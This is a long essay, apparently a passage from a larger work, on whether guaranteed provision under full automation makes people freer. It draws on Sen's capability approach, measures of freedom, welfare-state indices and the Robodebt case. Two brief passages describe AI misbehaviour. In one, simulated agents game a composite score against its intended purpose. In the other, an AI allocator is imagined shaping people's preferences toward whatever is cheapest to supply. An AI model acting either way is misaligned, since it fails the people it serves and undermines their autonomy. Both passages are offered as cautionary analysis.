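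These findings support guaranteed provision in one way, since it would let people leave jobs they don't want. But they also reveal a danger in full automation. If nobody needs human labour, people who want jobs will be out of work against their will, even if they have a comfortable income.

Social expectations also affect how people feel about being out of work. German researchers found that long-term unemployed people became more satisfied when they reached retirement age, though their income and daily routine barely changed. They now counted as retired, and retired people aren't expected to work. A British study found that unemployment hurts people's mental wellbeing less when their partner or many others in their region are also out of work. So part of the harm might disappear in a society where nobody had to work. However, job loss raises mortality more where local unemployment is high,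 which is some evidence against this.

Lottery winners come closer than most people to having a free choice about whether to work. In studies in Sweden and the United States, 85 to 89 percent kept working, including in an American study where the average prize was worth about $7.2 million in today's money. Many Swedish winners took a few weeks of unpaid leave or cut their hours. But winners return to workplaces where their friends still have jobs, so we can infer little from their behaviour about what they would do if everyone had won.

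Chan and colleagues conclude that money alone is not enough to keep people well. They left out trials of basic income because most people in those trials still needed to work. Their main measures also concern wellbeing, which can be low in someone who is free and high in someone who depends entirely on a spouse. The review does cite evidence on dependence, including a finding that women with their own income are better able to leave unhappy marriages.

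### Is free time enough?

The social psychologist Marie Jahoda studied unemployment in the Austrian village of Marienthal in the early 1930s. She argued that, besides pay, a job gives people a timetable, regular activity, contact with others, status and a part in a common purpose. Anca Gheaus and Lisa Herzog make a philosophical version of this argument in *The Goods of Work (Other Than Money!)* (2016), adding the chance to excel at something. John Danaher and Sven Nyholm (2021) warn of an "achievement gap" if machines take over the difficult tasks.

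A serious objection to the idea that people would be freer without work is that free time gives people little freedom if nothing they could do with it would matter. For example, a cook might spend years perfecting a fish soup, only to find that a machine makes a better one and that nobody would go hungry if she stopped.

Marx's example of the composer is a good answer to the worry about difficulty. Writing a symphony is hard even when the world already has plenty of music. The philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as voluntarily trying to overcome unnecessary obstacles, and many people find such obstacles absorbing. People still devote their lives to chess, even though a computer beat the world champion in 1997. Chan and colleagues cite studies finding that older people who volunteer for as little as an hour a week tend to be healthier and more satisfied. However, healthy people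 may be more likely to volunteer.

Recognition is harder to replace. Weeks could fairly answer that paid work distributes it badly, since a woman who looks after her dying father earns less respect than a man who sells advertising. People could learn to admire other things, but being admired is different from being needed. Chan and colleagues report that volunteers benefit more when they feel appreciated. Some needs of this kind would remain even if machines could do the work, since a frightened child wants her own mother however well a robot could look after her. But for people without close relationships, a job may be the only place where anybody would notice their absence, and neither a dividend nor an allocator can make someone miss them.

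The objection is much weaker as a defence of making people work for a living. Someone who wants a timetable and colleagues can join an orchestra or a volunteer fire brigade while receiving guaranteed provision, but someone who needs a wage cannot easily leave her job. A society worried about aimlessness could organise such activities without making people's livelihoods depend on taking part.

Demanding projects need resources as well as time. A poet in regime C would need little from the allocator beyond food, housing and other basics, so she would be free to write almost as soon as she no longer had to earn a living. Maria would still need a kitchen, ten tables and a place to put them, and an astronomer might need a telescope that a thousand other people also wanted to use. How much freedom Maria and the astronomer gained from not having to work would depend on how the allocator handled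 their requests.

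## How can the freedom given by guaranteed provision be measured?

If an allocator gave Maria and the poet identical packages, they would not be equally free, because her plans need much more equipment than the poet's. So before anyone can say how much freedom guaranteed provision adds, they have to decide what to measure.

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen proposes measuring freedom by what people can actually do and be. He thinks the obvious alternatives, the amount people receive and their satisfaction, are poor measures.

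### What income and happiness leave out

Income can be a very misleading guide to how long people live. *The Concept of Development* (Sen, 1988) cites World Bank figures for 1984, when South Africa had a national product of $2,340 per head and a life expectancy of 54 years, while China had $310 and 69 years. This is partly because South Africa's income was very unequally distributed. But Sen thinks income would be a poor guide even if everyone had the same amount, because it is only a means. For example, two people with different metabolic rates can eat the same meals and end up differently nourished.

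Utility, the economists' term for happiness or the satisfaction of desires, at least concerns what goods do for people. *Equality of What?* (Sen, 1979) tests this measure with the example of a disabled man who gets half as much utility from any given income as a "pleasure-wizard" does. A utilitarian wants the largest possible total utility, so she gives more money to whoever gains more from it. Suppose the two have 100 to share and utility rises with the square root of income. The total is then highest when the disabled man gets 20 and the pleasure-wizard gets 80, which leaves the disabled man with a quarter of the pleasure-wizard's utility. Sen objects that utilitarianism worsens a disabled person's disadvantage when he gains less from extra money, though Sen does not claim that disabled people in general gain less.

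Equalising people's utility would help a man who cannot climb stairs, unless he was cheerful because of his temperament, low hopes or a belief that he will be rewarded in heaven. In that case he would have no claim to extra help, even though his disability would be unchanged.

Philosophers call preferences adaptive when people come to want only what they can get. Sen wrote that someone ill-fed and unsheltered may still rank high in happiness if he has learned "to take pleasure in small mercies". An allocator that relied on satisfaction surveys would count it as a success if Maria gave up on her restaurant and stopped minding. Her choices would not reveal the problem either, because she would no longer ask for a kitchen. But a lost ambition is not always a sign of deprivation. If she ran a restaurant for a month and hated it, she would have a good reason to stop wanting one. The difference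 is whether the option was really open to her when she lost interest.

Rawls avoided these problems by comparing people's "primary goods", such as rights, opportunities and income. On that measure, the disabled man should get the same as anyone else. Sen accuses Rawls of "fetishism" for treating goods as the advantage itself and overlooking what they do for people. The problem extends beyond a few hard cases, because people's needs also vary with climate, working conditions and body size.

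### From goods to capabilities

Sen put his alternative into symbols in 1985, and Schokkaert, in *The capabilities approach*, explains them. The starting point is what a person achieves with the things she has:

b = f(c(x))

Here x is a bundle of goods, such as a bicycle and a sack of rice. The characteristics of those goods, c(x), such as the energy in the rice and the speed at which the bicycle can carry a rider, are the same for everyone. The function f describes how a particular person uses them. The result, b, is a list of her functionings, the things she manages to do or be, such as being well fed or getting to work. Someone who cannot balance gets no mobility from the bicycle, so f differs from person to person.

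Most people could obtain several bundles of goods and could use each of them in several ways. If X is the collection of all the bundles a person can get, and F is the collection of all the ways she is able to use them, her capability set is:

Q(X) = { f(c(x)) : f in F, x in X }

Her capability set contains every combination of functionings she could achieve by using any bundle within her reach in any way open to her. It represents all the lives she could lead, though she will lead only one of them. Sen's standard illustration is a rich man who fasts for religious reasons and a poor man who has no food. They have the same functioning, since both are undernourished, but only the rich man's capability set includes being well nourished.

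A conversion factor is anything that affects how much a person can do with her goods. It may be a feature of her body or a skill such as reading, without which books are of little use. It may also be a feature of her society. Appearing in public without shame requires more expensive clothes in some countries than in others, so people may need different amounts of money to have the same capability.

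An allocator could therefore enlarge someone's capability set by giving her more goods, which adds to X, or by making goods more useful to her, which adds to F. A man in a wheelchair gains a great deal when his railway station gets a lift, which he could not buy with a monthly payment of ordinary size. Sen notes that being healthy or literate depends on public services as well as on what people own, though he leaves open whether the state is the cheapest provider of those services.

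Sen also separates a person's wellbeing from her agency, which is her pursuit of whatever goals she has reason to value, even those that do her no good. If Maria spends her evenings organising tenants against a landlord and loses half her sleep, her wellbeing may fall while she achieves more of her goals. A benevolent allocator could aim at either wellbeing or agency, but if it aimed only at wellbeing, it might try to make her sleep instead of organising.

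Cohen thought Sen put too much weight on choice. *Capability and Freedom* (Pettit, 2001), which defends Sen, reports that Cohen charged him with an "athletic" image of people, as if good things were valuable only when people got them by their own choice and effort. A baby benefits from milk that somebody else gives her, and adults benefit from clean water without doing anything to obtain it. This is a good reason to count an allocator's provision as a benefit even when people didn't ask for it. But the provision makes people freer only if it lets them do something they could not do before.

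### Cash or provision in kind?

Suppose Maria and her neighbour Daniel each have 1,000 a month left after rent and food. Both are interested in an evening course at 300 a month, a share in a workshop at 500, and a car at 700. Daniel is disabled and must spend 400 a month on a helper.

| Situation | What the person can have | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Maria has 1,000 in cash | nothing; course; workshop; car; course and workshop; course and car | 6 |
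| Daniel has 1,000 in cash and pays 400 for his helper | nothing; course; workshop | 3 |
| Daniel has 1,000 in cash and someone else pays for his helper | the same six as Maria | 6 |
| Maria has 500 in cash and a free share in the workshop | nothing; course; workshop; course and workshop | 4 |

With equal incomes, Daniel can choose from half as many combinations as Maria. Paying for his helper corrects this, which is the main argument for matching provision to need.

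In the last row, the allocator has spent as much on Maria as before, but she can no longer have the car, with or without the course. She would get both combinations back if she could sell her workshop share for its full price. If she could sell it for only 400, she could have the car, but not together with the course. If she had to attend the workshop, she would have only two possibilities left, the workshop with the course or without it.

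Provision in kind can also enlarge the set of combinations open to Maria. Suppose the allocator could supply the car and deduct only 200 from her cash. With the car and 800 to spend, she could have any of the eight possible combinations of the three things, including all three. Full automation might make such savings common. But they favor regime C, in which an allocator controls production, over regime B, a market with a large dividend, only if the allocator supplies goods more cheaply than competing sellers would. If automation lowers the market price of cars just as much, cash would give Maria at least as many options.

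### Why counting options fails

The numbers in the table are useful because every combination that Maria lost was one she might have wanted. Counting is much less reliable as a general measure of freedom. In 1990 two economists showed that it follows from assumptions that sound harmless. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three axioms for comparing sets of options:

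1. Any two sets that contain only one option offer the same freedom.
2. Two options offer more freedom than one of them alone.
3. If someone adds the same new option to two sets, or removes the same option from both, the set that offered more freedom still does.

They proved that the only ranking consistent with all three axioms orders sets by how many options they contain. Four ways to travel (train, bus, bicycle and car) show how the proof works. By the first axiom, the train alone ties with the bus alone. The third axiom then implies that the two still tie when the bicycle is added to each, so train and bicycle tie with bus and bicycle. By the same reasoning, bus and bicycle tie with bus and car, so every pair ties with every other pair. By the second axiom, any pair beats any single option. Since train and bus beat bus alone, adding the car to both sides shows that three options beat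 two. Repeating these steps ranks sets of every size by number alone.

Pattanaik and Xu themselves called the counting principle "naive". Sen rejected the first axiom in his reply, *Welfare, Freedom and Social Choice*. He imagined a woman who wants to walk home from her office. In one case she may only walk, and in the other she may only hop on one leg. She has one option in each case, but it would be strange to call her equally free in both.

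This first axiom is the main limit on how sets of options can be ranked. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, weakened the other two, so that an extra option need not add any freedom and removing a shared option may change the ranking. The first axiom still left only two kinds of ranking. One treats all sets as equally free, and the other counts options, perhaps up to a limit beyond which more make no difference. So anybody who wants a better measure has to consider what the options are and how much people care about them.

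The third axiom causes a different problem when options resemble each other. Adding a red bus gives a town that has only a train a second way to travel, but it gives a town that has only a blue bus just another colour of bus. An allocator instructed to maximise the number of options might supply ten buses in ten colours, which would not give anyone ten times as much freedom.

Something similar happened to a more sophisticated score in a recent simulation. In *The Human Utility Factor*, Kandasamy (2026) proposed a measure that multiplies scores for agency, wellbeing and economic stability, and trained simulated agents to increase it. The agents scored well with a great deal of automation and little redistribution, contrary to the measure's purpose. Kandasamy concluded that such a score needs a separate minimum for redistribution. A simulation with three agents cannot establish how a real allocator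 would behave, but it illustrates the danger of giving one a single number to maximise.

### Options for someone who may change her mind

Another possibility is to judge a set of options by the best one. Foster describes a graduate called Jill who would most like to be a civil engineer. On this measure, she would lose no freedom if every other career were closed to her, because her favourite would remain. That seems wrong, partly because she might change her mind.

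Foster therefore also considers a measure based on a list of all the preferences Jill might turn out to have. One set offers at least as much freedom as another if its best option is at least as good according to every preference on the list. Sometimes neither set passes this test against the other, and then the measure does not rank them.

This handles Maria's workshop better than counting does. When her six combinations fell to four, all four were among the original six, so she gained no options, and she lost some freedom if she might have wanted the car. Suppose the allocator had instead replaced 500 of her cash with the car. She would still have had six combinations, but the workshop with the car would have replaced the course with the workshop. Measured by counting, her freedom would be unchanged. On Foster's measure, neither set offers more freedom than the other if she might have come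 to prefer either of those two combinations to everything else. That seems right, since only Maria could say which she would rather have.

The measure depends on how many preferences are on the list, and the better an AI allocator could predict a person's choices, the fewer preferences it would list. If the allocator could predict Maria's choice with certainty, the list would contain only one preference. Her other options would then have no value on this measure, and the allocator could remove them without reducing her score.

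One answer is that people also care about how a choice comes about. Foster's Jill becomes a teacher in several versions of the story. In one, society has ruled out engineering for women; in another, a village chief pressures her; in a third, an official chooses for her. Even if she would have chosen teaching anyway, she has less control over her life in these versions than if she had decided freely. So an allocator that always guessed correctly what Maria wanted and delivered it would still reduce her control over her life if she could not have decided otherwise.

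The economist Kaushik Basu pointed out that what one person can have often depends on what others choose. If a town's workshop has ten places, an official could truthfully tell each of a thousand residents that she may have one, but if they all asked, 990 would be turned away. Adding up what each resident could have separately would therefore exaggerate how free the town was. Cohen's ten prisoners were in the same position, since each was free to leave only while the others stayed.

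A person's freedom may also be limited by weak willpower. *Nicolas Côté on measuring freedom* (2020) discusses Weak-Willed Willy and Resolute Regina, who have the same four ways to spend each evening. Both would love to go drinking with friends but have decided to work because they have deadlines to meet. Regina usually manages to work, and Willy's name suggests that he doesn't. If freedom is what people can actually achieve, as Sen holds, the two differ in freedom despite having the same options. This makes freedom even harder to measure, since few people would want an allocator to assess their willpower before deciding what they are free to do.

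### Who decides which capabilities matter?

Sen's formula does not separate important functionings from trivial ones. Being able to vote and being able to choose among forty shampoos are both capabilities. The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum addresses this with a list of ten central capabilities, including bodily health, practical reason, play and control over one's environment. She holds that a just society must bring everyone up to a threshold in each of them, and that a great deal of one cannot make up for too little of another. On this view, Daniel should have a helper because he cannot live a decent life without one, not because it would give him back his six combinations.

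Sen refuses to fix a list of capabilities in advance. He wants each society to choose and weigh them through public discussion, partly because their importance changes. He thinks it was reasonable for India to concentrate on elementary education and basic health in 1947, but that internet access later became important too. In *Deciding How to Respond*, Fourie (2025) similarly proposes that policymakers use structured public discussion to judge what an AI system would enable people to do.

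Critics have accused both approaches of paternalism. With Nussbaum's list, a philosopher seems to decide what a good life contains. She replies that governments should secure each capability and leave people free not to use it, so someone with enough food may still fast. Her reply works well when people can decline what is provided and cash would be no better for them. But if an allocator built theatres because play was on the list, Maria could decline the tickets but would still lack the stove she would have preferred.

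Public discussion does not remove the danger of paternalism, because a majority can be paternalist too. Capabilities are supposed to be opportunities that people have reason to value, and someone must judge whether a reason is good enough. Schokkaert mentions interviews with poor South Africans, many of whom considered Coca-Cola very important because they saw it as a superior product of the rich world. A committee of nutritionists would probably have left it off a list of things people have reason to value. In *Sen’s Capability Approach and the Many Spaces of Human Well-being*, the interviewer, Clark, still prefers Sen's approach to measures of income or happiness, but he concludes that the lines between goods, functionings and utility are less firm than Sen implies. This is an argument for an allocator to give people some money that they can spend without having to explain why.

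Scholars also disagree about whether Sen meant governments to add up capabilities. Baujard and Gilardone (2015), in *Sen is not a capability theorist*, argue that adding them up repeats the method he criticised in welfare economics, with capabilities in place of utility. If they are right, a programmer who told an allocator to maximise total capability could not claim to be applying Sen's theory. The public would have to keep debating what the allocator should provide after it had started work.

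### Tests for an allocator

A single score would hide too much, so it makes more sense to measure separately the range of lives people can lead, how secure those options are, how much control people have over the form their provision takes, and whether they can do without it.

A measure of range should account for differences between people as well as between options. An allocator does well if Daniel, Maria, the poet and someone with unfashionable tastes can each pursue a life they care about. The average number of options would not show whether they can, and neither would a survey of people who had stopped hoping for anything other than what they have.

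Security matters because most worthwhile plans take time. If Daniel has a 5 percent chance each month of losing the payment for his helper, his chance of keeping it for a whole year is only about 54 percent, so he would be unwise to sign a year's lease on the workshop. His average number of combinations might be high even though he could not rely on any plan that needed the payment.

Maria lost control over the form of provision when the allocator replaced half of her cash with the workshop share. The natural test of this control is whether she can exchange what the allocator gives her for something else of similar cost. Nobody can cash in a personal share of a railway lift, so for goods like that people would need a say in what the allocator builds.

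People should also be able to refuse what the allocator offers and produce things for themselves. Sen points out that fasting differs from starving because a person who fasts could have eaten. In the same way, cooking a meal when a machine would have brought one differs from cooking because there is nothing else to eat. Full automation could make such choices possible for nearly everyone. But Maria would need ingredients, tools and permission to use them, so an allocator that fed her very well but kept every kitchen for its machines would fail this test.

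This freedom is hard to observe because nobody can see the options people didn't take. Schokkaert describes a questionnaire with more than 60 indicators of capability, which researchers used in national surveys in Britain and Argentina. When they tried to apply Nussbaum's list to an existing British survey, they found no suitable question for some capabilities and had to use people's level of education as a proxy for "senses, imagination and thought". An allocator could also record every request it refused. This would be better evidence than most surveys provide, though it would not include requests that people had given up making.

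### Autonomy and the first welfare theorem

Economists often judge an economy without measuring freedom. According to the first fundamental theorem of welfare economics, a competitive market reaches a Pareto-efficient outcome under certain conditions, meaning that no feasible change could make somebody better off without making somebody else worse off. The theorem assumes that people know what they want and choose for themselves, and that machines are only tools.

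Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, asks when the theorem still holds if artificial systems choose on people's behalf and influence what they want. In this model a person's welfare, W(x, r, s), depends on her goods (x), the rights that affect her autonomy (r), and the institutions around her (s). The right to overrule a shopping assistant might belong to r, and the law on who pays for its mistakes might belong to s. Perrier classes each artificial system as a tool, a delegate acting for somebody, or a being whose own welfare counts, but doesn't claim that any present system belongs to the third group.

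Perrier proves that a market equilibrium is efficient in this broader sense if seven conditions hold:

1. Everyone settles whose welfare counts before trading begins.
2. Every right that affects welfare has a price, an assigned holder or institutional protection.
3. Each delegate wants what the person it acts for wants, or else the agency costs it bears lead it to choose as she would.
4. Nobody can manipulate another's autonomy, beliefs or preferences without paying compensation or being subject to rules about it.
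5. Prices or institutions take account of where things come from, their quality, who is liable for them, and whether AI systems do what they should.
6. Everyone takes prices as given and chooses the best bundle they can afford, and the allocation of tools is fixed.
7. People's welfare varies continuously with what they have, and some small change in what they buy would always make them better off.

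The proof follows the classical one. Suppose another feasible arrangement made Maria better off and nobody worse off. Her new bundle must cost more than she can afford, or she would already have chosen it. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least as much as their present one, or they could have bought something slightly better within their budget. The new bundles would therefore cost more in total than the present ones. But at equilibrium prices, no feasible arrangement is worth more than the present one, so no such improvement exists.

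Perrier also puts a limit on the harm that a badly aligned delegate can do. Suppose a shopping assistant scores each of Maria's options within 5 points of the score she would give it. At worst it overrates a poor option by 5 and underrates her best one by 5, so the option it chooses is at most 10 points worse for her than her best one. This assumes that her welfare and the assistant's scores share a meaningful numerical scale, which is a strong assumption given Sen's criticisms of utility.

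An allocator violates the sixth condition if it sets prices or hands out goods directly, so the theorem applies to markets such as regime B but not to regime C. Regime C could still be efficient, because Perrier claims only that the seven conditions are sufficient for efficiency, not that they are necessary. The fourth condition is a useful warning for either regime. If an AI learned to deliberately adapt people's preferences to whatever was cheapest to supply, it could satisfy all those preferences while reducing people's autonomy.

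Efficiency is still a weak standard for judging how free people are. The theorem compares arrangements only after fixing the institutions and every right they assign or protect, so it can't be used to judge whether people should have more of those rights. An economy could meet all seven conditions even if Maria had six combinations to choose from and Daniel had only three, because paying for his helper would make some taxpayer slightly worse off.

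## What happened when welfare states took basic needs out of the market?

Rich democracies have guaranteed some of their citizens' basic needs for more than half a century, so we can check whether such guarantees made people freer. Public social spending was just over 30 percent of national income in Austria, Finland and France in 2024, according to the OECD's *Social spending*. But spending doesn't reliably show what each person can rely on, since it also rises when more people need help. The thesis *The Political Economy of Immigration and Welfare State Effort* found a correlation of only 0.4 between European countries' social spending and the generosity of their benefits.

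### Labour as a fictitious commodity

A better measure grew out of an idea of the economic historian Karl Polanyi. In *The Great Transformation* (1944), he defined a commodity as something people produce for sale. He argued that labour does not fit this definition because it is "only another name for a human activity which goes with life itself". He therefore called labour a fictitious commodity, and thought that a society which left it entirely to the market would destroy the people who supplied it.

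In *The Three Worlds of Welfare Capitalism* (1990), the Danish sociologist Gøsta Esping-Andersen compares workers with washing machines. A manufacturer can store washing machines until the price improves, but a worker with no other means cannot hold out for long. He calls the remedy decommodification, which does not require ending wage labour. It is the degree to which people can keep "a socially acceptable standard of living independently of market participation".

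People who depend less on the market can still be under someone's control. Esping-Andersen describes an American textile firm that opened a factory in Haiti in the 1970s and hired the best workers by paying slightly more than the local wage. The factory closed within months. The managers had not known that Haitian workers expected a boss, whom they called Papa, to repair a worker's mother's house if it burned down and to help when a child fell ill. Such help made workers less dependent on the market than Americans were, but dependent on the boss who provided it.

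### Scoring eighteen countries

Esping-Andersen scored 18 countries on their pensions, sickness pay and unemployment benefits in 1980. For sickness and unemployment, he looked at four things: the share of a standard worker's after-tax wage that the benefit replaced, the weeks of work needed to qualify, the days of waiting before the first payment, and how long payments could last. He gave each country 1, 2 or 3 points on each, depending on how far it was from the average. He counted the replacement rate twice and multiplied the sum by the share of the workforce that the scheme covered:

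score = coverage × (2 × replacement rate + qualifying period + waiting days + duration)

A country with 3 points for its replacement rate (which counts double), 2 for its qualifying period, 3 for waiting days and 2 for duration would have 13 points. If its scheme covered 85 percent of workers, its score would be 0.85 × 13, or about 11.

For pensions, he counted the minimum and standard pensions twice each, and the years of contributions required and the share of the cost that individuals paid once each. He then multiplied the result by the share of people over pension age who received a pension. He gave means-tested schemes a coverage of one half because they attach so many conditions to payment. The highest possible total is 48.

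| Country | Pensions | Sickness | Unemployment | Published total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 13.0 |
| United States | 7.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 | 13.8 |
| New Zealand | 9.1 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 17.1 |
| Canada | 7.7 | 6.3 | 8.0 | 22.0 |
| Ireland | 6.7 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 23.3 |
| United Kingdom | 8.5 | 7.7 | 7.2 | 23.4 |
| Italy | 9.6 | 9.4 | 5.1 | 24.1 |
| Japan | 10.5 | 6.8 | 5.0 | 27.1 |
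| France | 12.0 | 9.2 | 6.3 | 27.5 |
| Germany | 8.5 | 11.3 | 7.9 | 27.7 |
| Finland | 14.0 | 10.0 | 5.2 | 29.2 |
| Switzerland | 9.0 | 12.0 | 8.8 | 29.8 |
| Austria | 11.9 | 12.5 | 6.7 | 31.1 |
| Belgium | 15.0 | 8.8 | 8.6 | 32.4 |
| Netherlands | 10.8 | 10.5 | 11.1 | 32.4 |
| Denmark | 15.0 | 15.0 | 8.1 | 38.1 |
| Norway | 14.9 | 14.0 | 9.4 | 38.3 |
| Sweden | 17.0 | 15.0 | 7.1 | 39.1 |

Esping-Andersen saw three groups in these totals: English-speaking countries with a liberal tradition at the bottom, mostly continental countries with Catholic or authoritarian traditions of welfare in the middle, and social democratic Scandinavia at the top. Japan's total is wrong, since its three scores add up to 22.3, which would put it in the bottom group.

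The ranking was also quite new. No Scandinavian country belonged to a high-scoring group before 1950, when Britain had the highest score of all.

The scores describe an average worker with an ordinary employment record. Sweden's 39.1 means that such a worker could fall ill, lose her job or grow old without losing much income, but not that she could live on benefits if she chose not to work. Esping-Andersen wrote that a highly advanced system would pay people an income whatever their reason for needing it. Moving up his scale therefore brings a country closer to a basic income, which none of the 18 countries had.

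### The recalculation and the newest figures

Lyle Scruggs and James Allan rebuilt the index in 2006 from new data on each country's programmes. Some countries changed position, and the three groups looked much less distinct. The original points system had exaggerated some differences because countries just either side of a cut-off received different scores. Scruggs and Allan therefore also built a version with a continuous scale.

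Scruggs has since extended the data to 21 countries. *Fifty years of welfare state generosity* (Scruggs and Ramalho Tafoya, 2022) reports that some social democratic countries were still less generous than Germany in the mid-1970s. Several of the best-known social democratic welfare states have since made the largest cuts.

*The end of welfare states as we know them?* (Sowula, Gehrig and colleagues, 2023) follows Sweden, Germany and Britain to the end of the 2010s. Sweden remained the most generous overall, but the generosity of its unemployment insurance fell by about 40 percent between 1992 and 2019, to slightly below Britain's level in the early 1980s. The share of workers covered by that insurance fell from about 87 percent in 1998 to 66 percent in 2019.

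Germany's score barely changed, partly because it reflects only the first six months of unemployment. In 2004, a single person who had earned an average wage received 55 percent of it in the second year of unemployment. After the Hartz reforms, which moved the long-term unemployed onto social assistance, the figure fell to 27 percent in 2005 and 17 percent by 2011. Those figures would matter more than the official score to someone deciding whether to risk losing a job.

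### Leaving a job

Pensions have done the most to free people from employers. The OECD's *Recent pension reforms* counts 33 people aged 65 or over for every 100 aged 20 to 64 in its member countries in 2025, and projects 52 by 2050. Most of the older group no longer work, and nobody makes them apply for jobs. However, they gained this freedom only in old age, and most spent decades earning the right to a full pension.

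Unemployment insurance gives younger workers much less freedom to quit. In Germany, someone who leaves a job without a good reason can lose up to twelve weeks of benefits. Insurance of this kind would still protect Maria from ruin if her boss fired her, so she would feel less pressure to laugh at his jokes.

Some schemes did let people stop working. In *Social policy and the least well-off*, Kenworthy cites Dutch disability benefits in the early 1980s and Danish unemployment benefits before the mid-1990s, which had no effective time limit. He thinks these schemes became too generous for the good of the worst-off. They are also evidence that people had gained a real choice not to work, though some may not have chosen to leave their jobs. Esping-Andersen says employers came to like old-age pensions as a way to shed less efficient older workers at other people's expense.

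Health insurance allows a more exact test. Most working Americans get their insurance through a job, either their own or a relative's. When people stay in a job to keep its insurance, economists call it job lock. Brigitte Madrian (1994) compared workers who had much to lose by giving up an employer's policy with those who had less, such as workers with a second policy through a spouse. She estimated that job lock reduced the share of insured workers who left their jobs voluntarily each year from 16 percent to 12 percent. Kanika Kapur (1998) used a different comparison group and found almost no effect. Since 2014, insurers have not been allowed to reject people for already being ill, so Madrian's estimate is probably too high for today.

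Public insurance can also affect whether people work at all. Tennessee removed about 170,000 adults from its public scheme in 2005, and Craig Garthwaite, Tal Gross and Matthew Notowidigdo found that many then looked for and found jobs. Some had apparently been working less because they did not need an employer's insurance. But when Oregon used a lottery to offer places in its public scheme in 2008, Katherine Baicker and colleagues found no significant change in employment. So guaranteed health care clearly makes some people, such as a mother with a sick child, less dependent on an employer, but nobody has shown that it does so for most workers.

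### Leaving a partner or a parent

Feminist scholars objected that Esping-Andersen's standard worker was in effect a man with someone at home to look after his children. Protection against losing a job did not help a woman who had never had one, and she often had no insurance record of her own. The sociologist Ann Orloff (1993) proposed asking whether a woman could set up and keep a household without a husband's income. For many women, the first step towards independence was paid work, so a policy that paid men well and kept their wives at home could reduce dependence on the market while making wives more dependent on their husbands.

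Esping-Andersen had written that socialists wanted individuals to be independent of family as well as the market, but his index did not measure dependence on family. Women's shorter careers and lower pay still leave them with smaller pensions. Across OECD countries, women's pensions were on average 28 percent lower than men's in 2007 and 23 percent lower in 2024, according to the OECD's *Pensions at a Glance 2025*.

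Ruth Lister proposed a companion measure called defamilisation, which is how far an adult can keep a decent standard of living through paid work or benefits, without relying on relatives. Esping-Andersen took up the idea in *Social Foundations of Postindustrial Economies* and compared countries by services such as day care for small children and home help for old people.

Policies that make people less dependent on the market do not always make them less dependent on their families. Huber and Stephens, in *Revisiting van Kersbergen's contrast of Christian democratic vs. social democratic social policy*, found that long periods of either left-wing or Christian democratic government went with generous benefits. The left-wing periods also went with more day care and parental leave, but the Christian democratic periods had little or no effect on either. They trace this to the ideal of a male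 breadwinner whose wife looks after the children.

Young adults gain from the same kind of independence. A Swedish student can get a grant and a loan from the state whatever her parents earn, so they cannot stop her from studying philosophy by refusing to pay. Swedes leave home at about 22 on average and Italians at about 30, according to Eurostat. But rents, jobs and customs also differ between the two countries, and some Italians in their twenties presumably prefer to live with their parents.

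### What the state asks in return

Governments have often used welfare to control how people live. Esping-Andersen reports that Denmark once denied its means-tested pension to people who had not repaid earlier poor relief, and that New Zealand refused assistance to divorced people because it considered them immoral. In the 1960s Alabama stopped aid to children if their mother had a sexual relationship with an able-bodied man, even if he gave the family nothing. The number of children receiving aid fell by about 16,000 in two and a half years, before the US Supreme Court struck the rule down in 1968. Three years later, the Court allowed New York to stop a mother's payments because she would not let a caseworker visit her home.

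Today's conditions on welfare benefits mostly concern work. Britain's National Audit Office found that 24 percent of people who claimed Jobseeker's Allowance between 2010 and 2015 had their payments stopped or reduced at least once as a penalty. In 2018 Arkansas began requiring some adults with public health insurance to report 80 hours of work or similar activity a month, and more than 18,000 people lost their insurance within months. Benjamin Sommers and colleagues found no increase in employment. They estimated that more than 95 percent of the people the rule targeted already met it or should have been exempt, so many probably lost their insurance because of the paperwork.

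Conditions like these require officials to collect information about people's earnings, health and relationships. Taxpayers can reasonably want some checks, since a disability benefit that anyone could claim would leave less for disabled people. But BIEN's *AI is speeding up the deadline for basic income* (2026) points out that AI may harm people who fit none of the official categories, such as a designer who loses her contracts but doesn't count as unemployed. An unconditional payment would reach her without an investigation. Some investigations would still be necessary, because somebody would have to establish that Maria's neighbour Daniel needs a helper.

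### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how much harm automated checks can do. Australians on benefits had to report their earnings every fortnight. From 2015 the government compared these reports with the tax office's record of each person's annual income. The system divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's earnings for each fortnight.

Suppose a man earned $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then lost his job and claimed benefits for the second half. He reported truthfully that he was now earning nothing. The system averaged his $26,000 income for the year to $1,000 a fortnight, including the 13 fortnights he was on benefits, and calculated a debt. To avoid paying, he had to prove his real earnings, which could mean finding payslips several years old.

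The federal judge Bernard Murphy found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them. A royal commission in 2023 called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

The government's own lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging income was not a lawful basis for the Robodebt debts, but officials went ahead because the scheme promised large savings. A more intelligent system would not confuse an average with a fortnight's pay, as Robodebt's simple arithmetic did, but it would not have changed what officials wanted. The victims eventually got their money back because they had remedies outside the welfare system. They could go to court, journalists could publish their stories, and a new government set up the royal commission after winning an election.

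### How far the precedent reaches

In *AI could destroy the labor market* (2026), the American policy analyst Matt Bruenig argues that ordinary social democratic policies could deal with AI's effects on the distribution of income. He says that markets pay people only for working or owning things, and that most people at any one time do neither. They are children, pensioners, students, carers, or people who are ill or unemployed. If rich countries already support all these people, supporting more people without wages would be a familiar problem on a larger scale.

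The American figures roughly support his claim, since only about 163 million of some 340 million people had jobs in 2025. But many of the rest live on the wages of someone in their household, the dependence that feminists objected to. Existing schemes also miss many people who need them. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* agrees with Bruenig that the United States doesn't need special programmes for displaced programmers, but notes that many unemployed people do not qualify for unemployment insurance or cannot easily claim it.

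Full automation would also change who pays for the welfare state. Income taxes and social security contributions bring in about half of tax revenue in OECD countries, and most of this comes from wages. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) therefore includes scenarios for the US budget in which a larger share of income goes to capital. A government could tax machines, land and profits instead, but their owners would have good reason to resist or to move what they could abroad.

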